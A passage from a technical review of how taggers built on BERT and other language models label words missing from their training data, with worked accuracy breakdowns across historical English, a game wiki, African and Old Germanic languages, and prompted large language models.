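An earlier experiment, in *DagoBERT* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2020), gives partial evidence on what fine-tuning adds. BERT received a sentence with a gap, such as *this jacket is ___*, and a base word, such as *wear*, and ranked the affixes that could complete the word. It scored 1 if it ranked the correct affix first, 1/2 if second, and so on. For suffixes, BERT without fine-tuning scored about 0.3, compared with 0.07 for random guessing.

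Fine-tuning helped much more when the base words in the test could also appear in training. In that condition, the score rose from 0.43 for derived words that occurred once in the data to 0.98 for those that occurred 64 to 127 times. When the test used only new base words, the score stayed near 0.42 at every frequency. Much of the gain in the first condition therefore came from learning particular words, which doesn't help with a word missing from the labelled text. Some general knowledge of endings and sentences did carry over. The experiment doesn't show how much of that was knowledge of form, and its task is the reverse of tagging, since the model has to produce the suffix.

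### Splitting words at morpheme boundaries

A morpheme is the smallest meaningful part of a word, such as *un-*, *wear* or *-able*. BERT's tokenizer splits words into pieces using statistics on letter sequences, and the pieces often don't match the morphemes. It splits *superbizarre* so that the first piece is *superb*, which suggests nearly the opposite of the word's meaning, and it splits *overseasoned* into *overseas* and *oned*.

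Hofmann and colleagues tested whether it matters how a word is split into pieces. They fine-tuned one BERT model with its usual splits and another, called DelBERT, with splits between stems and affixes. Both models had the same vocabulary and differed only in which pieces they used for a word. The task was to infer something about a word's meaning from the word alone, namely whether it came from favourable or unfavourable Amazon reviews, from physics or computer science papers, or from entertainment or discussion forums on Reddit. DelBERT's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.64, 0.72 and 0.70 on the three tasks, compared with 0.62, 0.70 and 0.66 for BERT. People who tried 100 words from each set got between 71% and 78% right.

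DelBERT outperformed BERT only on rarer words. For words that occurred more than 500 times in the data, BERT did as well or better. This fits the distinction between stored and computed meanings, because how a word is split hardly matters once a model has stored its meaning.

Most of the useful information for these tasks was in the stem. On the Reddit words, a model that received only the stem scored 0.68, higher than ordinary BERT, which received the whole word. A model that received only the affixes scored 0.60. A part-of-speech tagger mostly needs the suffix, which in English largely determines the word's class, so some splits that obscure the meaning are harmless for tagging. BERT's tokenizer splits *applausive* into *app*, *laus* and *ive*, which hides *applause* but leaves the adjective ending whole. Its split of *overseasoned* is worse for a tagger because *-ed* ends up inside the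 piece *oned*.

Later work has found the same effect in more models. Batsuren, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Subword Tokenization*, call a split "alien" if at least two of its pieces fail to match meaningful parts of the word, as in *j* + *ogging*. They fine-tuned four models to decide whether a definition fits a word, and tested them on words absent from the fine-tuning data. Accuracy, in per cent, depended on how each model's tokenizer treated the word:

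| Model | Word in vocabulary | Morphological split | Alien split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 93.3 | 71.4 | 67.2 |
| BERT | 95.3 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 72.4 | 66.8 |
| DeBERTa | 95.9 | 75.5 | 68.4 |

In a second task, closer to tagging, the models had to judge whether a word was inflected, derived or a compound. Alien splits lowered their scores by about three to seven points. These comparisons are weaker than DelBERT's because they compare different words, and those with alien splits may also be rarer or odder than the rest. The first column shows how large such differences can be, since words in the vocabulary are mostly common ones that the model saw many times in pretraining.

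Morphological splitting ought to matter more in languages with long chains of suffixes. The Turkish word *evlerimizden*, "from our houses", consists of *ev* (house), *ler* (plural), *imiz* (our) and *den* (from). *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) reviews earlier comparisons for Turkish, which had mixed results. Erkaya and Güngör kept suffixes whole and got small but consistent gains over BERT's method in part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition. Toraman and colleagues compared five tokenizers on six tasks and found the ordinary statistical ones strongest overall, with a morphological tokenizer slightly behind. A third group found that larger vocabularies also help Turkish models recognise names, up to somewhere between 128,000 and 256,000 entries. A larger vocabulary includes more whole words and long pieces, which is another way of relying on memory.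 Morphological splitting therefore seems to help most with rare words whose meaning matters, and to help taggers less reliably.

### One ending, two word classes

The piece *er* ends both *teacher*, a noun made from a verb, and *taller*, the comparative of an adjective. A tagger that treated the piece as a single cue would confuse the two. In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) tested whether pretrained models treat it this way. They trained RoBERTa for a few steps on one sentence, teaching it to prefer *tall* to *taller* in *The man was ___ than the boy*. They then measured how far this preference for the shorter form spread to other *-er* words in other sentences.

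In a network with random weights, the change spread only between words that shared a final piece, whether or not they belonged to the same class. In the pretrained network, it spread between words of the same class. The average shift in log-odds was 1.73 within a class, which multiplies the odds of the shorter form by about 5.6, and practically zero between classes. After pretraining, words from different classes hardly affected each other even when they shared a final piece.

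The separation between classes was less clean for words with several pieces. Rozner and Shain scored it as the probability that a same-class pair shows more transfer than a mixed pair (chance is 0.5). Single-piece words scored 0.98 and multi-piece words 0.80. When the model saw only the word, without its sentence, single-piece words kept their near-perfect score, while multi-piece words fell to 0.68. Rozner and Shain suggest that the model relies more on context for multi-piece words. Unseen words usually have several pieces, so their class would be less clear without the sentence.

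Part of the drop may come from the method, which works awkwardly when it replaces a multi-piece word, such as *merrier*, with a single piece, *merry*. Comparing the model's vectors directly separated multi-piece words much better, with a score of 0.92, but only at the best layer, which Rozner and Shain chose using the correct answers. The vectors probably contain the class information, but the model may use it less consistently for multi-piece words.

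BERT's mistakes with suffixes also follow word class. In the *DagoBERT* experiment, the fine-tuned model tended to confuse the verb-forming suffixes *-ate*, *-ify* and *-ize* with one another, and did the same with the noun-forming suffixes *-ity*, *-ment* and *-ness*. These confusions would not harm a part-of-speech tagger.

### Rule or analogy

A model could infer a word's class from its ending in two ways. It could apply a general rule, such as "words in *-ize* are verbs", to any new word. Or it could compare the new word with similar words it has stored and choose the class most of them have. The two methods usually give the same answer, so a test to distinguish them needs words on which they differ.

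Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied how English turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in *-able* mostly take *-ity* (*availability*) and those in *-ish* take *-ness* (*selfishness*), but those in *-ive* and *-ous* vary between the two. They invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings and tested GPT-J, a left-to-right language model whose pretraining text is public. They then compared its choices of noun ending with those of two simpler models fitted to the same text.

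The first of these learns rules of varying generality and applies the most reliable one that fits the new word. The second stores every example and adds up similarities. For a new adjective $x$, it computes for each suffix $c$

$$S_c(x) = \sum_{w \in c} n_w \, \mathrm{sim}(x, w),$$

where $w$ runs over the stored adjectives that take $c$, and it chooses the suffix with the larger total. In one version $n_w$ is 1 for every word, so each type counts once. In the other, $n_w$ is the number of times the resulting noun occurs, so each token counts.

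The rule model and the similarity model can give different answers for the invented adjective *pepulative*. The rule model chooses *-ity* because its best rule for adjectives in *-tive* assigns that suffix. The similarity model also chooses *-ity* when it counts types, since 88 adjectives in *-lative* take *-ity* and 27 take *-ness*. When it counts tokens, it chooses *-ness*, because close neighbours have frequent *-ness* forms, such as *manipulativeness*, which occurs 1,544 times, compared with 26 for *manipulativity*. GPT-J also chose *-ness*.

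For *-able* and *-ish*, all the simple models matched GPT-J equally well. For *-ous*, the token-counting similarity model agreed with GPT-J on 70% of the words, against 66% for the better of the two rule models. For *-ive*, the figures were 69% and 66%, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The invented words therefore provide only modest evidence for analogy over rules.

In a second test, Hofmann and colleagues used real words. If GPT-J formed regular nouns by rule, it should prefer the correct form (*selfishness* over *selfishity*) as confidently for rare nouns as for common ones. They found that it was always more confident about common nouns, even with the most regular endings, and concluded that GPT-J does not use a rule for any of the endings. This clearly shows that the model stores regular words. It is weaker evidence about new words, because a model could store the words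 it has seen and still apply something like a rule to the rest.

If analogy is the better account, an unseen word's label depends on the labels of similar stored words, and not just on its ending. Common words also have more influence than rare ones. TnT avoided this influence by collecting its statistics on endings from rare words only, but pretraining has no such filter. However, GPT-J had to choose a noun rather than a tag, and a tagger that sees the whole sentence has other evidence to correct for the influence of common words.

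People seem to count types. When 22 native speakers judged the invented adjectives, the type-counting similarity model matched them best, with 76% agreement for *-ive* and 64% for *-ous*. GPT-J reached 63% and 50%, and the newer and larger GPT-4 reached 44% and 40%. People also find a rare word such as *precancellation* familiar because they recognise its parts, but GPT-J does not treat rare words as more familiar when their parts are recognisable.

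### Characters instead of subwords

A subword model has more direct access to the spelling of some words than others. In *templatize* the ending is a separate piece, but *stabilize* is a single entry in BERT's vocabulary, and nothing in its starting vector marks the final letters. The model has to learn from usage that the two words are alike. A model that reads one character at a time receives the letters *ize* at the end of both words, much as TnT did. A wrong letter changes only one of that model's inputs, but it can change all the pieces of a subword split. Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama 2 recovered the intended word in only about 40% of such cases.

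Character models need longer input than subword models and have no ready-made units, so they must learn that *i*, *z* and *e* belong together before they can use them as a suffix. For Turkish, Toraman and colleagues found that character-level models did worse than subword models, while Altinok found them competitive in named entity recognition under some conditions. Characters may help there because recognising names often depends on fine details of spelling. These scores cover whole test sets, so they don't show which kind of model does better on words missing from the labelled text.

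A model that reads every letter may still not extend a pattern as people do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) reports on five kinds of character-level model trained on Spanish verbs. In some of these verbs, the "I" form shares its stem with all the subjunctive forms but not with the "you" form. For example, *poner* (to put) has *pongo* (I put) and the subjunctive *ponga*, but *pones* (you put). The best models learned this grouping for real verbs. With invented verbs, they carried the shared stem across the subjunctive forms but not to the "I" form, whereas Spanish speakers extended it most readily to the "I" form. The models had to produce verb forms, which is harder than labelling them, so a character-level tagger could still use a regular ending well.

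## Scoring seen and unseen words separately

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a tagger labels unseen words, because most words in any text have been seen in training. Scoring the two groups separately shows how much accuracy the tagger loses on each under domain shift, and which group an improvement helps. This requires no new labels and no change to the tagger. Separate scores can't prove that the tagger used spelling, since it may have labeled an unseen word correctly using the sentence or what it learned in pretraining.

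### The procedure

The split takes four steps:

1. List every word form in the labelled source text on which the tagger trained. Leave out source text held back for testing, because the tagger never learned from its labels.
2. Decide when two forms count as the same word, and whether punctuation counts at all.
3. Mark each token of the target test text as seen (IV) if its form is on the list, and as unseen (OOV) if it is not.
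4. Compute accuracy for each group, then for each tag within each group, and record how many tokens lie behind every score.

The second step can move many tokens from one group to the other. Early Modern writers capitalised common nouns such as *Writs*. Case-sensitive matching counts *Writs* as unseen even when the newspaper text contains *writs*. Case-insensitive matching counts it as seen, so if a tagger mistakes it for a proper noun because of its capital, the error lowers accuracy on seen words. A third group, for words seen only with different capitals, separates these cases. Punctuation marks are nearly all seen, so including them lowers the share of unseen tokens.

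The unseen rate also depends on what is counted. *DeformAr* (2025), an analysis of named entity recognition in Arabic and English, defines it as the share of word types in the test text that are missing from the training text. Counting subwords instead of words lowers the rate, much more in English than in Arabic. Pizzorno (2026), in *Correction as Annotation*, counts dictionary forms and finds that 68% of those in a sample of medieval Latin inventories are missing from the largest Latin treebank. None of these rates can substitute for the share of running words that are unseen, which is what overall accuracy depends on.

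Write $o$ for that share, $A$ for overall accuracy, and $A_{IV}$ and $A_{OOV}$ for accuracy on seen and unseen tokens. Then

$$A = (1 - o)\,A_{IV} + o\,A_{OOV}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad o = \frac{A_{IV} - A}{A_{IV} - A_{OOV}}.$$

The second form is useful when a paper publishes the three accuracies but not the unseen share.

### Three versions of BERT on Early Modern English

Han and Eisenstein report all three accuracies for their taggers of Early Modern English, which learned their labels from the Penn Treebank. The test set has 488,054 tokens from 115 documents. In the main comparison, only the first letter of each tag counts, so all verb tags are equivalent, as are all noun tags.

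Besides the frozen and fine-tuned versions of BERT, they built a third tagger, AdaptaBERT. They first trained BERT to fill in hidden words in a mixture of modern text and unlabelled text from the rest of the historical corpus. They made ten versions of each passage with different words hidden, and went through the whole set three times. Then they fine-tuned the model on the Penn Treebank labels as before. The first stage took 12 hours on one graphics card and the second took 30 minutes. Accuracy on Early Modern English, in per cent, was:

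| Tagger | All words | Seen words | Unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT | 77.7 | 83.7 | 61.0 |
| BERT fine-tuned on the Penn Treebank | 85.3 | 90.4 | 71.1 |
| AdaptaBERT | 89.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

The first row gives an unseen share of (83.7 − 77.7) / (83.7 − 61.0) = 26.4%, and the second row gives the same. The third row gives 25%, but this is a ratio of two small differences, so rounding alone could put it anywhere from about 22% to 28%. The unseen share is therefore about 26%.

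With $o$ known, each gain can be split into contributions from seen and unseen words. Fine-tuning on the Penn Treebank raised accuracy by 6.7 points on seen words and 10.1 on unseen ones. Weighted by group size, these contributed 4.9 and 2.7 points to the overall gain of 7.6, so about two thirds of it came from seen words. AdaptaBERT raised accuracy by a further 0.4 points on seen words and 15.7 on unseen ones, which contributed 0.3 and 4.1 points overall. Unseen words therefore supplied over nine tenths of this second gain, although they make up about a quarter of the text.

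Two taggers with nearly the same overall accuracy can also have opposite strengths. Han and Eisenstein repeated the comparison on the full Penn Treebank tag set to include Yang and Eisenstein's older method, which also learns from unlabelled text. Fine-tuned BERT scored 78.4% overall and the older method 77.9%. BERT was more accurate on seen words (84.4% to 82.3%) but less accurate on unseen words (58.4% to 63.2%), where the older method had an advantage because its unlabelled text included the test set. AdaptaBERT reached 74.5% on unseen words without that advantage.

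These full-tag-set scores imply an unseen share of 23% rather than 26%. Punctuation may explain the difference. The two shares agree if about one token in eight is a punctuation mark and only the second comparison counts punctuation. Han and Eisenstein also probably miscopied the accuracy of Yang and Eisenstein's basic tagger on unseen words. They give 49.9%, which under the same identity implies an unseen share of 23.6%. The original figure in *Part-of-Speech Tagging for Historical English* is 48.96%, which implies 23.0%, the share reported in that paper.

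### Unseen by the tagger, familiar to the model

The 15.7-point gain on unseen words may not come from better use of endings, because 82.2% of the unseen tokens in the test set also occur in the historical text that AdaptaBERT processed without labels. The model could learn from the surrounding words there that *vnto* behaves like *unto*, whatever its spelling.

Scoring three groups of words separately would help: words with labels in the source text, words that occur only in the unlabelled adaptation text, and words in neither. The published figure of 86.8% combines the last two. If accuracy on words in neither text stayed at 71.1%, the average for unseen words before adaptation, then accuracy on words in the adaptation text was 90.2%, almost as high as on seen words. This is only an illustration, but it shows that adaptation may have taught the model about particular words and nothing general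 about spelling.

Spelling may also help a model label unseen words. A model trained on old text may learn that *-th* marks a verb, as in *hath* and *doth*, and apply this to verbs it has never seen. Han and Eisenstein found that the silent *e* Early Modern writers added to many words, as in *profite*, seldom caused errors in BERT-based taggers, even before adaptation. They suggest that the tokenizer splits off the final *e* as a separate piece, which receives no tag.

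A second experiment in the same paper gives a better idea of what exposure to particular words is worth. The task was to find names in tweets, without saying what kind of name each was. The labels came from newspaper text, and Han and Eisenstein varied the unlabelled tweets used for adaptation. The score is F1, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Unlabelled tweets used for adaptation | F1 |
|---|---|
| none | 57.7 |
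| the training tweets of the target dataset | 58.9 |
| the training tweets and a million others | 60.0 |
| the training tweets and the test tweets | 62.8 |

Adding the test tweets helped more than adding a million others. The test tweets came from a narrow period and concerned shootings and cybersecurity incidents, so adapting to them exposed the model to the names it would have to find. Training on labelled tweets instead gave 64.3, only slightly more. Han and Eisenstein call adaptation to the test set controversial, since most taggers must handle text written after they were trained. It is reasonable, though, for a historian with a fixed archive.

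### Differences in annotation

After adaptation, about two thirds of the remaining errors fall on seen words. These words make up 74% of the tokens and have an error rate of 9.2%, so they contribute 6.8 of the 10.2 percentage points of overall error. Many of these are not errors of understanding. AdaptaBERT's most frequent errors were on *to* (5,337), *all* (2,054) and *that* (1,792), which together account for about 18% of all its errors.

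*To*, *all* and *that* are common in modern English, but the Penn Treebank and the historical corpus label them by different rules. The tagger learned the Penn Treebank's rules, and applying them counts as an error where the historical corpus differs. The Penn Treebank has a single tag for every *to*, so the tagger generally fails to produce the preposition tag that the historical corpus requires in phrases such as *to Italy*. The historical corpus often labels *all* as a quantifier, which the conversion between tag sets turns into an adjective, whereas the Penn Treebank labels it a determiner. In *symptoms that showed up decades later*, the Penn Treebank labels *that* as a kind of determiner, and the historical corpus groups it with words that introduce a clause.

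These mismatches mostly affect seen words, so they make the gap between seen and unseen words look smaller than it is. If every error on *to*, *all* and *that* were due to annotation, correcting for them would raise AdaptaBERT's accuracy on seen words from 90.8% to about 93%. The gap would then be more than six points instead of four.

The unseen word with the most errors (306) is *al*, a short spelling of *all*. A tagger that correctly treated *al* as *all* would probably label it a determiner and be marked wrong, so some of these errors may be a result of successful adaptation.

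Yang and Eisenstein found that changing one line of the conversion, so that quantifiers became determiners, raised their basic tagger's overall accuracy by 0.78 points without any change to the tagger. They also found that the historical annotators tagged 16.6% of commas as sentence-final punctuation and 12.3% of full stops as sentence-internal punctuation. A researcher can catch most such problems by listing the most frequent errors on seen words before drawing conclusions about unseen ones.

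### When the unseen group changes

Han and Eisenstein also fine-tuned BERT on labelled text from the historical corpus, to see how well a tagger could do with the right training data. It scored 98.8% overall, 99.0% on seen words and 93.2% on unseen ones. The 93.2% is not comparable with AdaptaBERT's 86.8%, because the two figures describe different words. For the tagger with historical labels, "unseen" means absent from the historical training text. By the identity, such words make up between 2% and 5% of the total, compared with 26% before. The common old spellings now count as seen, so only a small group of rare words is still unseen.

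The tagger trained with historical labels also did worse on modern newspapers. It reached 92.4% accuracy on the Penn Treebank, while AdaptaBERT matched ordinary fine-tuned BERT at 98.2%. Part of the drop to 92.4% presumably reflects the same disagreements over annotation, which here count against the tagger trained with historical labels.

Yang and Eisenstein's experiment with spelling normalisation shows how misleading a moving boundary can be. They ran a program called VARD over the historical text, which replaces old spellings with modern ones where it can, and then applied the same basic tagger:

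| Text | Unseen share | Seen words | Unseen words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spelling | 23.0% | 81.7 | 49.0 | 74.2 |
| Normalised spelling | 13.5% | 81.2 | 48.1 | 76.7 |

After VARD normalized the spelling, accuracy fell on both seen and unseen words but rose overall, because many tokens moved from the unseen group to the seen group. In one sample sentence, VARD changed *wylde* to *wild*, a word familiar to the tagger. It left *ryottours* (rioters) unchanged, and words like that now make up more of the unseen group, which lowered accuracy there. The converted words joined the seen group, where accuracy fell slightly because VARD makes some mistakes.

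Judged only by the two middle accuracy columns, normalisation appears to do harm. An evaluation can avoid this by marking each token as seen or unseen once, using the original spelling and one fixed source vocabulary, and keeping those marks for every system compared. The tokens that VARD converted would then stay in the unseen group, and the improvement would appear there.

### Which words are unseen

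Unseen words differ from seen words in more than being unseen. Most are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, since the source text already contains nearly all determiners and conjunctions. Yang and Eisenstein's figures for Early Modern English show how uneven the distribution is:

| Tag | Share of tokens unseen (%) | Share labelled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 2.0 | 91.3 |
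| Determiner | 3.5 | 94.6 |
| Preposition | 6.9 | 82.8 |
| Adverb | 26.2 | 65.7 |
| Adjective | 32.2 | 48.6 |
| Singular common noun | 48.4 | 64.7 |
| Plural common noun | 59.1 | 73.9 |

Some of the gap between seen and unseen words is therefore a gap between easy and hard tags. Suppose 60% of the seen words are function words, which a tagger labels with 99% accuracy, and the rest are nouns, which it labels with 90% accuracy. Its accuracy on seen words is then 95.4%. Suppose also that 90% of the unseen words are nouns, which it labels with 88% accuracy, and the rest are function words in odd spellings, which it labels with 60% accuracy. Its accuracy on unseen words is then 85.2%. The overall gap is about ten points, but scores by tag show that the gap for nouns is only two points.

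Scoring each tag requires both recall and precision. The last column of the table shows recall, which for adjectives is the share of true adjectives that the tagger labelled as adjectives. A tagger that called every unseen word a noun would have perfect recall on unseen nouns, but its precision, the share of its noun labels that are right, would be lower because it would also label the other unseen words as nouns.

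Frequent types can also distort the scores. For example, an unseen group might consist of *thee*, with 216 errors in 272 tokens, and 100 other words that occur once each, 80 of which the tagger labels correctly. Accuracy by tokens is 136 out of 372, or 37%. If each type counts equally, it is 79%. Token accuracy is the right measure for estimating how many errors a tagged text will contain. Type accuracy is better for judging whether a tagger can label new words in general, because a single frequent word has little effect on it. A large difference between the two is a reason to look at the most common unseen words individually.

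### Simple rules for comparison

Accuracy on unseen words is hard to interpret without a simple baseline, such as labeling every unseen word a noun. In the newspaper sample that Tseng, Jurafsky and Manning examined, 65% of the unseen words were common or proper nouns, so this rule would have scored 65% with a tag set that merges all nouns. Frozen BERT scored 61.0% on the unseen words of Early Modern English. The rule would probably score below 65% on that text, because its unseen words include respelled function words such as *vnto* and *hym*. Still, the comparison suggests that BERT may do no better than the rule, which could be checked by running the rule on the Early Modern English test set.

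A better rule uses only the unseen word's suffix and ignores the rest of the sentence. It finds the longest ending that also occurs among rare words in the source text, smooths the tag counts as TnT does, and chooses the most probable tag. For seen words, the corresponding rule chooses the word's most frequent tag in training.

The tagger's margin over the suffix rule is a rough measure of what the sentence and pretraining contribute. If the margin is small, the tagger is probably relying mostly on the suffix, as one might expect given that Yang and Eisenstein's tagger lost accuracy on unseen words when they removed affixes from it. Even with equal scores, the tagger and the rule may fail on different words, so it helps to count how often they give the same wrong label.

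### From the *Wall Street Journal* to a fan wiki

Historical English changes spelling, grammar and annotation all at once, while a smaller study, *Cross-Domain Evaluation of POS Taggers* (Hansen and van der Goot, 2023), changes mainly the subject matter. Hansen and van der Goot trained two taggers on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on a wiki about *The Elder Scrolls*, a series of fantasy video games. The wiki text is mostly well edited, but it is full of invented names for places, creatures and ingredients. They avoided pretrained models to control what text the taggers had learned from. An unseen word is therefore really new to these taggers, and they can label it only from its spelling and its sentence.

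They also removed differences in annotation beforehand. They followed the Penn Treebank's guidelines for the wiki text, used one set of symbol tags for both texts, and relabelled every *to* in the newspaper text to match. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Test text | Tagger | All words | Seen words | Unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | Stanford | 96.95 | 97.14 | 90.37 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Bilty | 96.77 | 97.02 | 87.84 |
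| Wiki | Stanford | 94.19 | 96.30 | 78.37 |
| Wiki | Bilty | 94.58 | 96.47 | 80.41 |

The taggers lost less than one point on seen words. Fine-tuned BERT lost far more on seen words in Early Modern English. Nobody had reconciled the annotation of the common words there, but the language was also further from the training text.

The identity makes it possible to divide the loss between two domains into three parts. With S for source and T for target,

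$$A^S - A^T = (o^T - o^S)(A^S_{IV} - A^S_{OOV}) + (1 - o^T)(A^S_{IV} - A^T_{IV}) + o^T(A^S_{OOV} - A^T_{OOV}).$$

The first term is the loss from having more unseen words, the second the loss from doing worse on seen words, and the third the loss from doing worse on unseen words. Unseen words make up about 2.8% of the newspaper and 11.8% of the wiki. The Stanford tagger loses 2.76 points, of which the three terms account for 0.61, 0.74 and 1.41. About half of the loss comes from the wiki's unseen words being harder than the newspaper's, and less than a quarter from there being more of them.

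The wiki text has only 2,084 tokens, and the published accuracies imply that 245 of them are unseen. The Stanford tagger labelled 192 of these correctly and Bilty 197, so Bilty's apparent two-point advantage comes from five tokens, which is well within chance. The drop of 7 to 12 points from newspaper to wiki is more secure, although with 245 tokens the uncertainty is still about five points either way.

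The gold labels are uncertain too. After two rounds of practice, the two annotators agreed on 152 of 164 tokens (93%), about the same as the taggers' accuracy on the wiki. Hansen and van der Goot list several cases where they think the annotation was wrong or debatable.

Most errors on unseen words involved proper nouns. Words such as *Khajiit* and *Nord*, the names of fictional peoples, are capitalised but often serve as common nouns or adjectives. Both taggers also labelled capitalised ordinary words, such as *Strength* and *Endurance*, as proper nouns. They handled the ending *-s* inconsistently, labelling the character name *Nikulas* as plural and *Scrolls* as singular.

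Although capitals misled the taggers on some words, they were the main evidence for many more. When Hansen and van der Goot put all the training and test text into lower case, the Stanford tagger's overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.4%, and the share of proper nouns it found fell from 94% to 46%. Bilty's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 88.3%, and the share of proper nouns it found fell from 96% to 35%.

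### How well the unseen share predicts accuracy

If accuracy on seen words and accuracy on unseen words each stayed the same across domains, overall accuracy would fall linearly as the share of unseen words rose. Eiselen and Gaustad, in *Domain Adaptation in Sequence Labelling*, tested this relationship on two South African languages. They trained taggers on government texts and applied them to school exam papers, magazines, newspapers, novels and doctoral theses. The taggers used word vectors pretrained on larger amounts of text, which could have made unseen words less of a problem.

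Accuracy fell in every new domain. Novels were the hardest, with accuracy dropping from 88.6% to 77.3% for isiZulu and from 96.5% to 85.8% for Sesotho sa Leboa. The share of unseen words alone accounted for 71% of the variation in accuracy for isiZulu and 81% for Sesotho sa Leboa. Adding a measure of how much two-tag sequences differ between source and target raised both figures to about 85%. For isiZulu, this measure alone predicted accuracy better than the share of unseen words did. Both new words and new grammar therefore reduce accuracy. The figures for variation come from only about twenty experiments per language, several of which reuse the same texts, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

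The share of unseen words is not comparable between isiZulu and Sesotho sa Leboa. The isiZulu word *ngiyamthanda* means "I love him" or "I love her", while Sesotho sa Leboa writes the same sentence as four words, *ke a mo rata*. Long words like *ngiyamthanda* are more likely to be missing from the training data. Some isiZulu taggers with more than 30% unseen words outperformed a Sesotho sa Leboa tagger with fewer than 20%.

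In the same experiments, Eiselen and Gaustad used the split to choose sentences to label. They took sentences with many unseen words, up to 10% of the target domain's text, and added them to the training data once labelled. For isiZulu novels this meant about 100 sentences, and accuracy rose from 77.3% to 82.7%. Adding roughly 21,600 labelled words from the other four new domains had about the same effect (82.6%). The gains were smaller elsewhere, with almost none for isiZulu exam papers.

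### Old Germanic poetry and prose

Poetry and prose in the same language can differ as much as two domains do. Miani, Stymne and Darwin (2025), in *Cross-Genre Learning for Old English Poetry POS Tagging*, fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT separately on equal amounts of poetry and prose. When tested on poetry, the model trained on poetry reached 96.1% accuracy and the one trained on prose reached 87.9%, using a common set of 17 tags.

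With the corpora's original tags, the same comparison gave 90.9% and 76.2%, so the apparent drop from changing genre nearly doubled. Part of the increase is an artefact of mismatched tags. The poetry corpus has 201 tags and the prose corpus 289, but they share only 173, even though both corpora come from the same project. Proper nouns are tagged NPR in one and NR in the other, so a tagger trained on prose is marked wrong on every proper noun in a poem, even when it recognises the word as a name.

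Miani, Stymne and Darwin (2026) later studied four languages in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Domain Transfer Learning for POS Tagging* and found larger losses outside English. On Old Norse poetry, a model trained on poetry scored 92.5% and one trained on prose 75.4%. On Old Saxon prose, a model trained on prose scored 89.1% and one trained on poetry 62.0%.

Miani and colleagues attribute these losses to structure, and the tag sequences do differ greatly. In their Old English samples of 5,668 sentences per genre, only 90 complete tag sequences occur in both genres. But these accuracies cover all words together, and the poems may also contain many words that the prose lacks. A separate score for unseen words could show how much of the loss is due to vocabulary, as with the wiki.

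### Language models that tag from a prompt

Large language models can now tag text from written instructions, without fine-tuning. Vidal-Gorène, Kindt and Cafiero (2026), in *Under-resourced studies of under-resourced languages*, tried this on ancient Greek, Classical Armenian, Old Georgian and Syriac, with models from 2024 such as GPT-4o. They put up to 500 labelled words in the prompt and tested the models on about 300 words from a different kind of text. To gauge how new the vocabulary was, they measured how many of its dictionary forms also occur in a labelled training corpus of 5,000 words:

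| Language | Types that overlap (%) | Tokens that overlap (%) | Best tagging accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 47.6 | 62.9 | 93.7 |
| Armenian | 52.7 | 67.2 | 87.1 |
| Georgian | 62.9 | 76.4 | 86.9 |
| Syriac | 43.4 | 42.2 | 72.8 |

Vidal-Gorène and colleagues conclude from the Syriac result, where most of the words are new, that the models can generalise from word structure. The evidence for this is thin, because the accuracies combine seen and unseen words, and the texts all come from published editions that the models may have seen in pretraining. The overlap figures do overstate how many test words came with labels, as the models were shown at most 500 of the 5,000 training words. Syriac has an added difficulty unrelated to vocabulary, since 46.5% of its test tokens combine several units, such as a particle and a noun, and need a compound label.

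Newer models score much higher. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, had models tag 15 English letters written between 1690 and 1784 by people ranging from paupers to nobles. The letters keep their original spelling, and the tagging scheme is fine-grained, with 139 different labels in the data. Accuracy reached about 97%, while macro F1, which weights rare and common labels equally, was about 87%. With only 5,681 tokens, some labels occur just a few times, so a few mistakes can sharply lower their F1 scores while barely affecting accuracy.

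The four-step split has no direct equivalent for a prompted model, because the model has no labelled source text from which to build a vocabulary. Its instructions contain the full tag set and many examples, but almost none of the words in the letters. It would be more useful to separate words in standard modern spelling from those like *grat* (great) and *destress* (distress).

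## Separating word form, context and memory

A high score on unseen words does not show whether form, context or memory produced it. *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses the example *Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917*. If the labelled text never contained *Romanov*, a tagger could still mark it as part of a person's name because many Slavic surnames end in *-ov*, because only a person can abdicate a throne, or because the pretraining text often mentioned the Romanovs.

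Researchers separate the effects of word form, context and memory by removing one and measuring how much the tagger's score drops. If they remove it from both the training and the test text, the tagger can learn to work without it, and the score reflects how much information the other sources contain. If they remove it only from the test text, the score reflects how well an ordinary tagger performs without a source it had in training. The unfamiliar input can then also cause errors, in addition to those caused by the missing information.

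### Replacing names with random strings

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, removed the form of names from both training and test text. They chose ACE2005, a collection of English texts with labels for people, organisations, places, buildings, vehicles and weapons, because its labels cover descriptions and pronouns as well as names. If only names had labels, a tagger could not distinguish *Putin* from *the president* once names had lost their form, since the two occur in much the same sentences. In ACE2005, 58.4% of the mentions in the test portion also occur in the training portion.

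In the first experiment, each name became a random string of words, the same one every time. Every *Putin* turned into *the united*, for example, and every *Bush* into *analysts*. In the second, every single mention got its own random string, so one *Putin* became *the united* and another *which girl*. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT tagger afresh on each version. Scores are in per cent:

| | Original text | One string per name | New string per mention |
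|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all mentions | 81.8 | 62.3 | 51.6 |
| Recall, seen mentions | 89.1 | 76.3 | – |
| Recall, unseen mentions | 79.1 | 46.7 | 54.0 |
| Precision, seen mentions | 83.4 | 82.5 | – |
| Precision, unseen mentions | 73.0 | 38.3 | 49.4 |

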